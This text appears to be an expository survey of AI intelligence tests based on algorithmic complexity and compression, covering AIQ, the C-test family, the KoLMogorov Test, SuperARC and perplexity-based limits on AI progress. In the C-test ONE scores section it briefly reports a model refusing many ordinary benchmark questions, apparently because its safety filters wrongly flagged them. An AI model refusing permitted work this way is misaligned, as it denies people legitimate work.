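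Agreement with expectations is weak support for the test, partly because researchers can count expected results in its favor without counting surprises against it. Kurek cites SARSA scoring below Q-learning, as expected, as an argument for the test's validity. He treats the unexpected result for SARSA(λ) as an interesting phenomenon for future research, though it could equally count against the test.

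The stronger requirement is predictive validity, meaning that AIQ scores forecast how well agents do outside the test. *Assessing Policy Optimization agents using Algorithmic IQ test* comes closest to showing this. Zeman found that the comparison between VPG and PPO resembled their results on other benchmarks, and he takes this as support for AIQ. But with only two agents, a worthless test would have an even chance of ranking them correctly. A convincing study would take perhaps twenty agents, fix their settings in advance, and compare their AIQ scores with their results on unrelated tasks such as video games or robot control. Neither Legg and Veness nor the Prague group reports such a comparison, and the tie between Q-learning and deep Q-learning suggests that the default version of AIQ would do poorly in it.

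None of these experiments includes a language model. All the agents are learning programs that enter each environment with no knowledge of the world. A full test with 10,000 programs and 100,000 cycles requires a billion decisions, or twice that if every program also has a reversed run. This takes little compute for an agent that uses a small table, but a great deal for a large model. A rough score would still be feasible for a large model. With a standard deviation of 50, about 400 programs give a margin of ±5. Running each for 1,000 cycles, both normally and reversed, would take 800,000 decisions. The score would be too imprecise to separate agents a few points apart, but it would show whether a language model learns from rewards in these environments at all.

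*SuperARC*, by Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, applies a different test, based on algorithmic information theory, to frontier models, but it measures compression and prediction, not the pursuit of reward in an unknown environment. A language model's AIQ score would also depend on the tools available to the model. If it could run code, it might write a Q-learning program to choose its actions, and the score would then mostly measure Q-learning.

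## Tests that grade difficulty by the shortest program

AIQ favors simple environments without computing their complexity, whereas an older line of tests computes complexity and uses it to grade each question by difficulty. The computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo started this line in 1998 with the C-test and extended it to interactive environments around 2010. In October 2026 he returned to the original format, this time with a language model as the reference machine.

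### The C-test

Hernández-Orallo designed the C-test (C for comprehension) with Neus Minaya-Collado. Each question shows the start of a letter series and asks how it continues, as in many IQ tests. Psychologists usually measure the difficulty of such questions by trying them on people, but the C-test derives it from the series itself. *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests* (Hernández-Orallo, 2014) defines the difficulty as the series' *Kt*, which is the lowest total of length plus the logarithm of running time among all programs that output the series.

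The programs run on a minimal register machine, and the designers found the program that determines each series' *Kt* by trying programs one after another. An exhaustive search can find the exact value because *Kt* is computable, but it is slow. At ten million runs a second, the two trillion runs that Legg and Veness report for one 15-symbol program would take over two days. Each extra symbol multiplies the search time, so the method works only for short programs.

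A question also needs a single defensible answer. *Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) gives the example of the series a, b, b, c, c. One rule writes the first letter once, the second twice and the third three times, so the next letter is c. Another rule writes a once and every later letter twice, so the next letter is d. The programs for the two rules are about equally long, so the C-test rejects the series. Showing a sixth letter would rule out one of them. The series a, b, c, a passes, because every short program that produces it continues with b. Hernández-Orallo calls this condition unquestionability. It excludes only alternative answers from programs of similar length. The formula that continues 2, 4, 6, 8 with 58 doesn't disqualify that series, because the formula is much longer than "add 2".

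With $N$ series at each difficulty $h$ from 1 to $H$, the score of a test-taker $\pi$ is

$$I(\pi) = \sum_{h=1}^{H} h^e \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathrm{Hit}(\pi, x_{i,h})$$

where Hit is 1 for a correct continuation and 0 otherwise. If $e = 0$, all difficulties count equally, and someone who solves everything up to difficulty 10 scores twice as much as someone who solves everything up to difficulty 5. A positive $e$ gives hard questions more weight. The universal intelligence measure does the opposite, since its weights shrink as complexity grows.

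Using complexity this way also makes the choice of reference machine matter less. If a new machine adds 5 bits to a task's shortest program, a difficulty of 40 only rises to 45, while the task's weight in a universal prior becomes 32 times smaller. As Hernández-Orallo notes, the invariance theorem gives complexities some stability as long as they are not very small, while tasks with the smallest complexities get most of the weight in a universal prior. This stability is weak for the C-test itself, because its sample questions have difficulties of only 9, 12 and 14.

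*Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) adds that *Kt* keeps the invariance property only if universal machines can simulate one another in linear time. If one machine takes ten times as many steps as another, the logarithm of its running time is larger by a constant 3.3 bits. If it takes the square of the number of steps, the logarithm doubles, so the difference has no upper limit.

In preliminary experiments, people did worse as the calculated difficulty rose, and they solved very few series of difficulty 8 or higher. Their scores also correlated with their results on an IQ test, which is unsurprising because letter series are a standard part of IQ tests. The fall in performance is more informative, because the designers calculated the difficulties without using any human answers.

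Neither result shows that the C-test works for machines. *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2012) discusses a simple program built on the observation that most IQ questions come in a few formats, such as filling in a missing letter or number. Such programs can score well on IQ tests, and probably on C-tests too, but can do almost nothing else. IQ scores predict other abilities in people because people who are good at letter series tend to be good at other things, which isn't true of a program written for letter series.

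### The anytime test

Letter series are also passive, since nothing the test-taker does affects what comes next. In *Measuring universal intelligence* (2010), Hernández-Orallo and Dowe therefore tried to turn Legg and Hutter's interactive environments into a practical test for any person, animal or machine. They called it an anytime test because the examiner can stop it at any moment and still get a score, which becomes more accurate with more time. The table shows what they changed.

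| Universal intelligence measure | Anytime test |
|---|---|
| Includes environments where the agent's actions make no difference | Admits only environments that can tell agents apart |
| An agent acting at random may score well or badly | Rewards balance, so a random agent expects 0 |
| An environment may take arbitrarily long to respond | Environments must react immediately |
| Uses Kolmogorov complexity | Uses a computable measure of complexity |
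| Fixed weights favor simple environments | The choice of environments adapts to the agent, and complex ones count for more |
| Ignores how fast the agent is | Some versions take speed into account |

Adapting the test's difficulty to the agent saves time, because the examiner learns little from very easy or very hard environments. If an agent always succeeds at complexity 10 and always fails at 20, the examiner learns most from the environments in between. Psychologists use adaptive tests for the same reason.

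The test also excludes environments in which an agent can get stuck with rewards that no longer depend on its actions. This rules out the punishing environment in Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior, which never rewards an agent again once it departs from the prescribed policy. But some real mistakes are irreversible, and the test cannot measure whether an agent avoids them.

### People against Q-learning

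Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and three colleagues tried out these ideas in a Spanish research project called anYnt, which ran from 2009 to 2011. Their environments consist of cells connected by actions. A character called Good moves between the cells leaving positive rewards, and another called Evil leaves negative ones. Both repeat the same fixed sequence of moves but start in different cells. The agent sees all the cells and does best by learning where Good will go next.

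Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2011), in *Evaluating a reinforcement learning algorithm with a general intelligence test*, first compared four programs in environments of 3, 6 and 9 cells. The first acted at random. The second, a follower, moved onto Good's cell if it was adjacent and otherwise moved at random. The third, an "oracle", had access to Good's position one step ahead, and the fourth, Q-learning, used a table of expected rewards. In one eight-cell environment, after 10,000 steps, the random agent averaged about 0, the follower nearly 0.5, Q-learning about 0.63 and the oracle about 0.83.

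They estimated the complexity of each environment by compressing its description with gzip, a standard file compressor, and multiplying the compressed length by the length of Good and Evil's sequence. For the eight-cell environment, gzip reduced the description from 119 characters to 60, and the sequence has 9 moves, so the complexity is $60 \times 9 = 540$. Q-learning scored lower in more complex environments, but complexity barely affected the other three programs' scores.

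*Comparing humans and AI agents* (Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues, 2011) then reported a similar test of 20 staff and doctoral students from a university department. Each person played seven environments, which had 3 to 9 cells and lasted 20 to 80 steps, and a Q-learning agent played the same ones. The screen showed Good and Evil as neutral symbols, so people had to work out which was which.

People earned an average reward of 0.237 and Q-learning 0.259, a difference that was not statistically significant. The published test statistic implies a margin of error of roughly ±0.07 on that difference, so the experiment would probably have detected a human advantage much above 0.05. Average rewards fell as complexity rose, with a correlation of −0.26 for people and −0.44 for Q-learning.

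Q-learning had some help, because before the test the researchers had tried 400 combinations of its settings on environments of this kind and kept the best. They also consider their sample small. Longer games might have favored Q-learning even more, because it needs many steps to learn and people already found some of the harder patterns very difficult.

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues favor the explanation that the environments were the wrong kind. Good and Evil never react to the agent, and nothing learned in one environment is much use in the next. People get much of their advantage from accumulated knowledge and from dealing with others, and this test gave them little opportunity to use either. The team wanted environments that would provide that opportunity. The anYnt project's page, *Anytime Universal Intelligence*, lists their proposal for a more realistic distribution of environments,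 named after Darwin and Wallace.

The researchers conclude that the test is not general enough, partly because they do not consider Q-learning very intelligent. One could also conclude that people are not much better than Q-learning at learning from nothing. Legg and Hutter had already suspected that some algorithms might score nearly as high as a human. No one can learn anything from the test if intuition always overrules a surprising score, but the researchers' conclusion has better evidence than intuition behind it. People can learn languages, trades and sciences, while tabular Q-learning fails at any task with too many situations to list, so equal scores predict their abilities outside the test very badly. This is evidence against these environments, but not against the anytime test's other ideas, because the experiment did not choose environments adaptively or measure speed.

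The complexity estimates were also crude. One sequence of 26 moves, each a 0, 1 or 2, compresses to 19 characters, or 152 bits. Writing each move with two bits would take only 52 bits. For strings this short, gzip's overhead is larger than the information in them.

Even with better compression, an environment's complexity would be a poor guide to its difficulty, as the follower's results illustrate. A longer sequence of moves makes the environment more complex, but "step onto Good if it is adjacent" works about as well as before. Hernández-Orallo later concluded that difficulty should depend on the complexity of the simplest policy that performs acceptably, rather than the complexity of the task. In the C-test the two are the same, because the program that generates a series is also the solution. In interactive environments they can differ, so he argues that Legg and Hutter's measure is not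 the natural generalisation of the C-test that people had thought it was.

### A language model as the reference machine

C-test ONE (2026) uses series again, but with a language model in place of the register machine. A program is now a description in plain English, and the model runs it by writing out the series described. Language models can run very short programs that no register machine could, such as "the kings and queens of England".

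The model also sets the length of each program. Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assign a probability to every possible next token. A token with probability $P$ costs $-\log_2 P$ bits, so one with probability 1/2 costs 1 bit and one with probability 1/1,000 costs about 10. The cost $c$ of a description is the sum over its tokens. Common phrases are therefore cheap and odd ones expensive. The difficulty of a continuation $s$, for someone who has seen the terms $t$, is

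$$Kt(s \mid t) = \min_p \{\, c(p \mid t) + \log_2 \tau(p \mid t) \,\}$$

where $\tau$ is the number of tokens the model writes, including its reasoning, before it has produced the answer. Because the model has already seen $t$, the description only has to supply whatever the visible terms leave unclear.

One question shows 13 terms that rotate through Michelin stars, basic tastes and days of the week. They begin "1 star, sweet, monday" and end "bitter, thursday, 2 stars". Sweet, sour, salty and bitter have already appeared, so the next term is umami. The main reference machine was Qwen3-14B, a small open model. Without a description, it got the stars and days right but went back to "sweet" after four tastes. It made the same mistake with the hint "basic tastes", which is 30.8 bits long. With the hint "5 basic tastes", which is 31.6 bits long, it succeeded after 1,184 tokens. The difficulty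 is therefore $31.6 + \log_2 1184$, or about 41.8 bits. Describing the whole series to someone who had seen none of it would take 131.5 bits.

Unquestionability now also depends on these complexity values. A rival description must reproduce the visible terms and then continue differently, and it counts if its complexity is at most 20.6 bits above that of the best description of the series. That margin is the complexity of the simplest clause that adds an exception to a rule. With only five terms visible, three rivals fell within the margin and ruled the question out. With 13 terms visible, the simplest rival exceeded the margin by 13 bits.

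A series that begins red 1, yellow 9, green 21, brown 71 is at the other extreme. The colors are snooker balls in order of value. The rule multiplies each ball's position by its value, squares the result, adds up the digits, adds the position, reverses the digits and halves the number if it is even. Brown is fourth and worth 4, so the steps give 16, 256, 13, 17 and 71, which is odd and stays the same. Qwen3-14B needed the complete rule, and the difficulty is 302.9 bits.

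Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash wrote the questions and the rival descriptions. Of 151 series, 107 had rules that gave the same terms every time Gemini ran them. Of these, 71 were unquestionable under Qwen3-14B. For 51 of those 71, Qwen3-14B could also produce the continuation from a description that didn't just list the answers.

### The scores

Twelve models each made three attempts at every question. An attempt counts as correct only if all five requested terms are right. The test measures a model's ability by the difficulty at which a curve fitted to its results falls to 50% accuracy. The last column gives the approximate value.

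| Model | Correct attempts on the 71 questions | Ability in bits |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 160 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 57% | 150 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 57% | 143 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 54% | 140 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 52% | 140 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 47% | 132 |
| GPT-5 nano | 38% | 110 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 38% | 102 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32% | 87 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 31% | 77 |
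| OLMo-2-7B | 9% | 9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8% | 9 |

Some of these numbers do not measure a single model's reasoning. Claude Fable 5.1 refused many questions, perhaps because its safety filters wrongly flagged cryptic series as attempts to get around them, and roughly two fifths of the answers counted as Fable's came from another model. GPT-5 nano ran out of tokens before answering on about a third of its attempts.

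The calculated difficulty predicted accuracy well, with a rank correlation of −0.79 over the 51 questions. Across the twelve models, 82% of attempts were correct on questions below 50 bits, 45% on those between 100 and 150 bits, and 10% on those above 190 bits. All 36 attempts at the snooker series failed.

Simpler measures did nearly as well on these questions. Counting the characters in the description of each series with the lowest *Kt* gave a correlation of −0.70, although character counts did much worse with the other two reference machines that Hernández-Orallo tried. The running-time term, which distinguishes *Kt* from Kolmogorov complexity, improved the correlation by only 0.01. A million tokens of reasoning add just 20 bits, so the time term will hardly matter unless computations become much longer.

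For the ten models that appear in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many other benchmarks, ability on C-test ONE had a correlation of 0.87 with the index. Nobody has reported a similar check for AIQ on a comparable scale. The result is good evidence of predictive validity, although with ten models the margin of error is wide, from 0.53 to 0.97. It also means that the test's ranking of models added little to the index. The new information is the difficulty of individual questions, which an examiner can estimate before any test-taker has solved them.

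That matters most for questions too hard for current models, where the evidence is thin. Only ten questions exceeded 190 bits, the point where GPT-5.6 Sol's fitted curve falls to one third. The model solved two of the ten on most of its attempts, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 3% to 56%.

### What the model adds and what it costs

The whole project used about 400 hours on a modest graphics processor and some 180 million tokens from commercial models for 151 questions. The original method needed trillions of runs to grade one short program. The project needed far less computation because it gave up exhaustive search. Gemini generates descriptions, and the reference machine runs only some of those with the lowest *Kt*. Searching every description in order of *Kt* would take around $2^{41.8}$ tokens (about four trillion) for the Michelin question and about $10^{91}$ for the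 snooker one.

The original C-test could give exact difficulties on a toy machine, while C-test ONE gives only upper bounds on a much richer one, because a simpler description may exist that nobody tried. The search for rival rules that fit the same terms can miss some for the same reason. The visible terms of one accepted question also fit a nursery rhyme, which is simpler than the intended rule, and most models failed that question.

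Difficulty also depends on the information already built into the reference machine, so the constant in the invariance theorem is a practical problem here. Two of the ten questions rated hardest took many bits to describe because their descriptions spelled out lists, such as the chess pieces and the colors of the rainbow. The six strongest models solved one on 61% of their attempts and the other on 78%, so a difficulty of 240 bits was far too high. Another question uses the series yra1, yra2, hcr3, lir4, yam5, which is made by spelling the months backwards, keeping three letters and adding a number. Its difficulty is 50 bits with Qwen3-14B as the reference machine, which needed only the hint "Month names reversed", but 128 bits with Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, which needed the whole rule.

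The ranking of the twelve models was much more stable, with rank correlations between 0.92 and 0.99 across three reference machines: Qwen3-14B, the smaller Qwen3-8B and Phi-4-reasoning. This is better evidence than the AIQ experiments, which changed details of a single programming language. But all three reference machines are language models that learned from human text, so their agreement is weak evidence that a machine with a different background would rank the models the same way.

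The test is also biased toward its reference machine. On 28 questions that both Qwen3-14B and Phi-4-reasoning could handle, each model's failures correlated more strongly with its own difficulty values than with the other's, by 0.18 for Qwen3-14B and 0.07 for Phi-4-reasoning. The other twelve models' failures correlated almost equally with both sets of values. Hernández-Orallo therefore left the reference machines out of the ranking. He included Gemini 3.6 Flash, although it had written, checked and marked the questions, and found that it had no advantage beyond the spread of the other models.

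Legg and Hutter wanted a measure free of the test writers' culture, a goal that C-test ONE deliberately abandons. Its questions are in English and draw mostly on Western culture, and the Michelin question mainly tests recall of the fact that there is a fifth basic taste. Hernández-Orallo regards knowledge as part of what the test should measure, and an examiner could choose a reference machine from another culture. But C-test ONE cannot put animals, people and machines on one scale, as the anytime test was meant to do. No people took C-test ONE, so there is no human score to compare with those in the table.

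A bit of ability measures how complex a rule a model can recover, when the rule is written for the reference machine, and not how much work the model did. In Levin's search, each extra bit of *Kt* doubles the work, and Hernández-Orallo suggests that the scale could therefore quantify the pace of AI progress. GPT-5.6 Sol's ability is 58 bits higher than that of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which corresponds to about $3 \times 10^{17}$ times as much blind search. GPT-5.6 Sol presumably did not use nearly that much more computation, because models find patterns by using what they have learned. Hernández-Orallo leaves the comparison with actual computing power to future experiments.

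## Compression tests of language models

In C-test ONE, a language model helps set the difficulty of the questions. Compression tests score the language model itself by how few bits it needs to reproduce some data. They don't require knowing the data's Kolmogorov complexity, because the length of any program that prints the data is an upper bound on it. If a model writes a 320-bit program that prints a string, the string's complexity is at most 320 bits, and anyone can confirm this by running the program. A model that finds a 300-bit program for the same string has done better.

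Such a score is computable and cannot overstate how well the model did, but it gives little idea of how much better the model could have done. The first million decimal digits of pi look random to a file compressor such as gzip, which relies on repetitions and frequent characters. It needs at least about 3.3 bits per digit, or some 415,000 bytes in total, while a program of a few hundred bytes can calculate all the digits. Someone who did not recognise pi could not tell from the compressed file that it was about a thousand times longer than necessary.

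### From predictions to code lengths

A language model can also compress data without writing a program. A standard method called arithmetic coding turns its token probabilities into a code. The code for a text $x$ has a length of about

$$L(x) = -\sum_i \log_2 p(x_i \mid x_1 \ldots x_{i-1})$$

bits, where $x_i$ is the $i$-th token. Suppose the model gives the four tokens of a short text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/16. The code takes $1 + 2 + 1 + 4 = 8$ bits, an average of 2 bits per token. Researchers usually use natural logarithms for this average and call it the loss, which is 1.386 here. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the power of the loss. In this example it is 4, so on average the model is as uncertain as someone guessing among four equally likely tokens. Loss, perplexity and bits per token are therefore the same measurement on different scales.

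Decoding the text requires the same model. Suppose the file has a million tokens of four characters each, and gzip uses 12 bits per token while the language model uses 2. The model has a billion weights, the numbers it learned in training, each stored in 16 bits.

| Description of the file | Bits for the text | Bits for the model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 32 million | None | 32 million |
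| gzip | 12 million | Very few | About 12 million |
| Language model without its weights | 2 million | Not counted | 2 million |
| Language model with its weights | 2 million | 16 billion | 16.002 billion |

Including the weights makes the description 500 times as long as the plain text. The weights are counted only once, however, so the model would compress better than gzip on a collection of more than 1.6 billion tokens, where the 10 bits saved per token would add up to more than the size of the weights.

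A file's compressed size gives an upper bound on its Kolmogorov complexity only if the total includes the model's weights. Leaving the weights out is reasonable when comparing how well two models predict text that neither has seen. But if the file was in the training data, a model that had memorised it would need almost no bits to encode it, because the weights would already contain it.

The sender doesn't have to copy the weights if the receiver starts with the training program and an untrained model, and trains the model on each piece of text after decoding it. The total is then the length of the program plus the code lengths of all the pieces, including the early ones, whose codes are long because the model still predicts badly.

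### The KoLMogorov Test

*The Kolmogorov Test* (Yoran, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem of the weights by giving the model a sequence of bytes and asking it to write the shortest program that prints them. The program can then reproduce the data without the model.

One of their examples is a sequence of 74 bytes, or 592 bits, that mixes an irregular list with runs such as 110, 113, 116. Gzip makes it longer because its overhead outweighs any savings. A language model with arithmetic coding needs 416 bits, not counting its weights. It learns to predict steps of 3, so the last number in that run takes only 2 bits, but the next number starts a new run and takes 11. A short program describes each run in 21 to 24 bits and takes 320 bits in total, including 181 to quote the irregular list.

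The real data in the test are speech recordings, Wikipedia text and human DNA, about a megabyte of each, cut into 128-byte sequences. Yoran and colleagues also generated synthetic sequences by running random programs in a small language of their own, with functions that create, modify and merge lists of numbers. They asked GPT-4o and three Llama 3.1 models for Python programs. They also trained models called SeqCoder on up to a million pairs, each a synthetic sequence and the program that generated it.

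The table gives the share of programs that printed the right sequence, followed by the average length of those programs relative to the gzipped data. A ratio below 1 means the programs compressed the data better than gzip on average.

| Data | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 405B | SeqCoder-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio, 16-bit | 69.5%, length 1.34 | 35.6%, length 1.66 | About 0% |
| Audio, 8-bit | 36.4%, length 1.43 | 15.0%, length 1.66 | About 0% |
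| Audio features | 83.8%, length 1.33 | 29.6%, length 1.58 | About 0% |
| DNA | 50.3%, length 1.73 | 24.8%, length 2.06 | About 0% |
| Text | 54.2%, length 1.94 | 6.5%, length 3.17 | About 0% |
| Synthetic | 44.7%, length 1.65 | 33.3%, length 2.18 | 92.5%, length 0.56 |

GPT-4o gets higher percentages on most of the real data than on synthetic sequences with obvious patterns, but the comparison is misleading because a program that only quotes the data counts as correct. When Yoran and colleagues inspected a sample of correct programs by GPT-4o and the largest Llama model, over 95% of those for real data just repeated the input, compared with about 20% for synthetic data. So on real data the percentages mostly measure whether a model can copy 128 numbers without a mistake.

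As sequences get longer, gzip compresses them better but the models do worse. On 8-bit audio, gzip reduces 16-byte sequences to 97% of their original size, 128-byte sequences to 62% and one-megabyte sequences to 40%. The largest Llama model's accuracy falls from 47% at 16 bytes to 14% at 128 bytes. Its correct programs at 128 bytes are 1.67 times as long as the gzipped data, or about as long as the raw data.

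SeqCoder-8B compresses the synthetic data to 38% of its original size, with the sequences it failed on counted at full length. It outperforms both gzip and a language model with arithmetic coding. Some of this advantage comes from the choice of reference machine. Yoran and colleagues measure the length of SeqCoder's programs in the language that generated the sequences, where a run of numbers is a single short instruction, but they measure Python programs by their gzipped size. They acknowledge that gzip is poorly suited to short Python programs.

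The limits of SeqCoder's training programs also partly explain its failure on real data. These programs combine at most five lists of up to 25 numbers, so they can produce at most 125 numbers without a pattern, slightly fewer than the 128 in each real sequence. The model did solve some shorter audio sequences, and more training examples helped. On 64-byte sequences, a smaller version still reached only 6.5% accuracy. Showing it the result of each line of code raised this to at most 8.7% but lowered its accuracy on synthetic data.

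The test also prevents a language model from using most of what it has learned. Knowledge of English makes it easier for a model to predict the next word of a Wikipedia sentence, but the program has to work without the model, and a description of English grammar would be far longer than the 128 bytes it is supposed to save. For a short piece of real text, the best program may well be little shorter than one that quotes the text in full. Including such knowledge would be worthwhile only for much longer sequences.

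Yoran and colleagues' test could saturate on a fixed set of sequences, although they argue that the uncomputability of Kolmogorov complexity prevents this. A model could find the shortest program for every sequence, and scores would then stop improving, though in general nobody could prove that they had reached the limit. Yoran and colleagues would respond to saturation by using longer sequences.

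All these models date from 2024. The one reasoning model in the comparison, OpenAI's o1-mini, performed about as well as GPT-4o. A current model that can run code could compare its program's output with the data, so it would probably make far fewer copying errors, but its programs would not necessarily be shorter.

### SuperARC and its estimates of complexity

SuperARC uses similar tasks, but Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues score the answers with their own estimates of Kolmogorov complexity instead of gzip. They think file compressors detect statistical patterns but miss regularities that only a program can capture, such as those in the digits of pi.

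Their estimates combine two methods. The coding theorem method runs a very large number of small Turing machines and counts how often each short string comes out. A string with a short program should come out often, so the estimate is

$$\mathrm{CTM}(x) = -\log_2 D(x)$$

where $D(x)$ is the share of outputs that equal $x$. If one output in 1,000 is a particular string, its estimated complexity is about 10 bits, and one in a million gives about 20.

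Longer strings almost never come out of such small machines. The block decomposition method therefore cuts a long string into blocks and adds up their estimates:

$$\mathrm{BDM}(x) = \sum_b \left(\mathrm{CTM}(b) + \log_2 n_b\right)$$

The sum includes each distinct block $b$ once, and $n_b$ is the number of times $b$ occurs. If a block is estimated at 25 bits and occurs 16 times, it adds $25 + 4 = 29$ bits rather than $25 \times 16 = 400$.

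As Vitányi objected, the unknown constant behind such estimates is far larger than the estimates, so they do not bound the complexity of any particular string. A code length does give a definite upper bound for a stated decoder.

Adding up the values of blocks introduces another error. A string that lists all 4,096 possible 12-bit blocks in numerical order has very low Kolmogorov complexity, because a program of one or two lines can print it. But every block is different, so if the method also uses 12-bit blocks, it gives this string the highest value possible for its length. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues even define the maximum of their scale as the case where every possible block occurs exactly once. The method can recognise a short program inside a block and exact repetition of blocks, but not a rule that connects different blocks.

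Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues regard uncomputability as an advantage because it keeps the test open-ended. They also report that their estimates rise more steadily than entropy or compressed file length as sequences become more complex, though they chose sequences whose complexity rose by both statistical and algorithmic measures. In earlier work with people, the estimates, unlike statistical measures, captured an ability to predict and produce random-looking sequences. These results support the estimates as a practical measure of regularity, but they do not address Vitányi's point about the constant.

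### What the SuperARC ranking measures

In one SuperARC experiment, three time-series models predicted the last digit of binary sequences with low estimated complexity. Lag-Llama was right 70% of the time, while Chronos and TimeGPT-1 barely reached 50%, the rate expected from guessing. In another experiment, language models wrote programs in various programming languages to produce sequences of numbers. Most of the correct programs just printed the sequence, as was also the case for real data in the KoLMogorov Test. Mathematica programs compressed sequences of medium complexity better than simple ones, because the language has many well-known sequences built in.

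The main ranking uses 100 short binary sequences. Each language model has to give a formula for every sequence, and the score is

$$\varphi = \delta_1 \rho_1 + \frac{\delta_2 \rho_2}{10} + \frac{\delta_3 \rho_3}{100}$$

Here $\rho_1$ is the share of correct answers with a genuine formula, $\rho_2$ is the share that only list the positions of the 1s, and $\rho_3$ is the share that copy the sequence. Each $\delta$ lies between 0 and 1 and is higher when the answer has a lower estimated complexity than the sequence. A model that copies every sequence scores $0.762/100$, or about 0.008.

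| Model | Genuine formula | Positions of the 1s | Copy | Wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.042 |
| o1-mini | 0% | 64% | 0% | 36% | 0.034 |
| Claude 3.7 | 0% | 81% | 0% | 19% | 0.033 |
| Claude 3.5 | 6% | 14% | 0% | 80% | 0.033 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.008 |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.000 |
| Claude 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.000 |

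Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues give AIXI and their own method a perfect score of 1.000. Nobody can run AIXI, and they explain that their method would score perfectly by design, since they also use it as the standard for the other models. The difference between 0.042 and 1.000 therefore doesn't measure how far language models fall behind a better system.

The language models' ranking mostly reflects how they answered. GPT-4.5 comes first because it listed the positions of the 1s every time, which Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues do not consider abstraction. Claude 3.5 found six genuine formulas, more than any other language model, but ranks below GPT-4.5. GPT-4o mini ranks above the larger GPT-4o because it copied every sequence.

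The researchers conclude that newer models have become worse at basic algorithmic reasoning while improving on tests made for people. But their ranking conflicts with most other evidence about these models. Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro 154 points and GPT-5.2 152 on its capabilities index, and both are much better than GPT-4o mini at mathematics and programming. A model that writes working software can copy a short string of 0s and 1s. If it gets all 100 answers wrong, it probably tried to write a formula where an older model just copied the string, or there was a problem with how the researchers requested or processed its answers.

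The scores stay stable when the 100 sequences are repeatedly resampled, but this shows only that the choice of sequences matters little. The same models scored considerably higher on sequences of integers. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues attribute this to memorisation and rank the models only on binary sequences. New integer sequences that no model could have memorised would be a better test of that explanation.

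### Perplexity as a limit on AI development

Compression also underlies a proposal for AI policy that requires no estimate of Kolmogorov complexity. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity as a shared measure of AI progress. He describes pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict a huge collection of text, as training a compressor, and he links to Shannon's source coding theorem for the equivalence between compressing and predicting. He wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that nobody crosses until researchers can better understand and monitor AI behavior.

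According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI tests its models on internal code that it keeps out of their training data. The loss on this code was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began to solve open mathematical problems when it reached about 0.76. If both models split the code into the same tokens, a model with a loss of 0.76 would need 23% fewer bits than GPT-3.5 to encode it. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, another 8 to 11% lower, but he does not know which abilities.

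Researchers therefore link a particular loss to a particular ability in hindsight. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the curve. Pachocki also admits that the lowest achievable loss is unknown. This is a practical case of the problem with Kolmogorov complexity. Nobody can compute how far the code could be compressed, so we can't tell from a loss of 0.76 how much lower it could go.

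Losses are harder to compare between companies than within one company over time. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI. Suppose two models both need 300 bits for the same paragraph. If one divides it into 200 tokens and the other into 300, they use 1.5 and 1 bits per token, so the second looks much better although both compress the paragraph equally well. Dividing by the number of characters instead removes this difference. The companies would still need shared test data, because each measures its loss on its own code.

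Even OpenAI's own curve may contain errors of this kind. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a concern that the curve does not correct for the change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. OpenAI also concedes that it has little held-out data. Taken at face value, the curve is nearly flat from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, a period of almost three years, and then falls steeply up to GPT-6.2. Mowshowitz concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from later stages of training.

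### Where loss and ability part

Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic in December and published the company's loss curve. He calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss leaves out the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. Developers can change the number by changing how they train or evaluate a model. And a limit on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

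oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists some of the losses and the models' scores on Anthropic's internal capability index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but differ by 22 points. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than GPT-4o, o1 and o3, but scores 12 points below o3. Three versions of Claude Sonnet, 3.5 to 3.7, have nearly equal losses but score 130, 133 and 140. Loss is still informative when comparing GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, which both answer without the long reasoning that o1 and o3 learned through reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has the lower loss and is more capable.

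Loss is an average over all tokens, but success at a task can depend on very few of them. Suppose a model raises the probability of the one crucial token in a 1,000-token proof from 1/100 to 1/2. This saves 5.6 bits, or less than 0.006 bits per token, but it may determine whether the model finds the proof.

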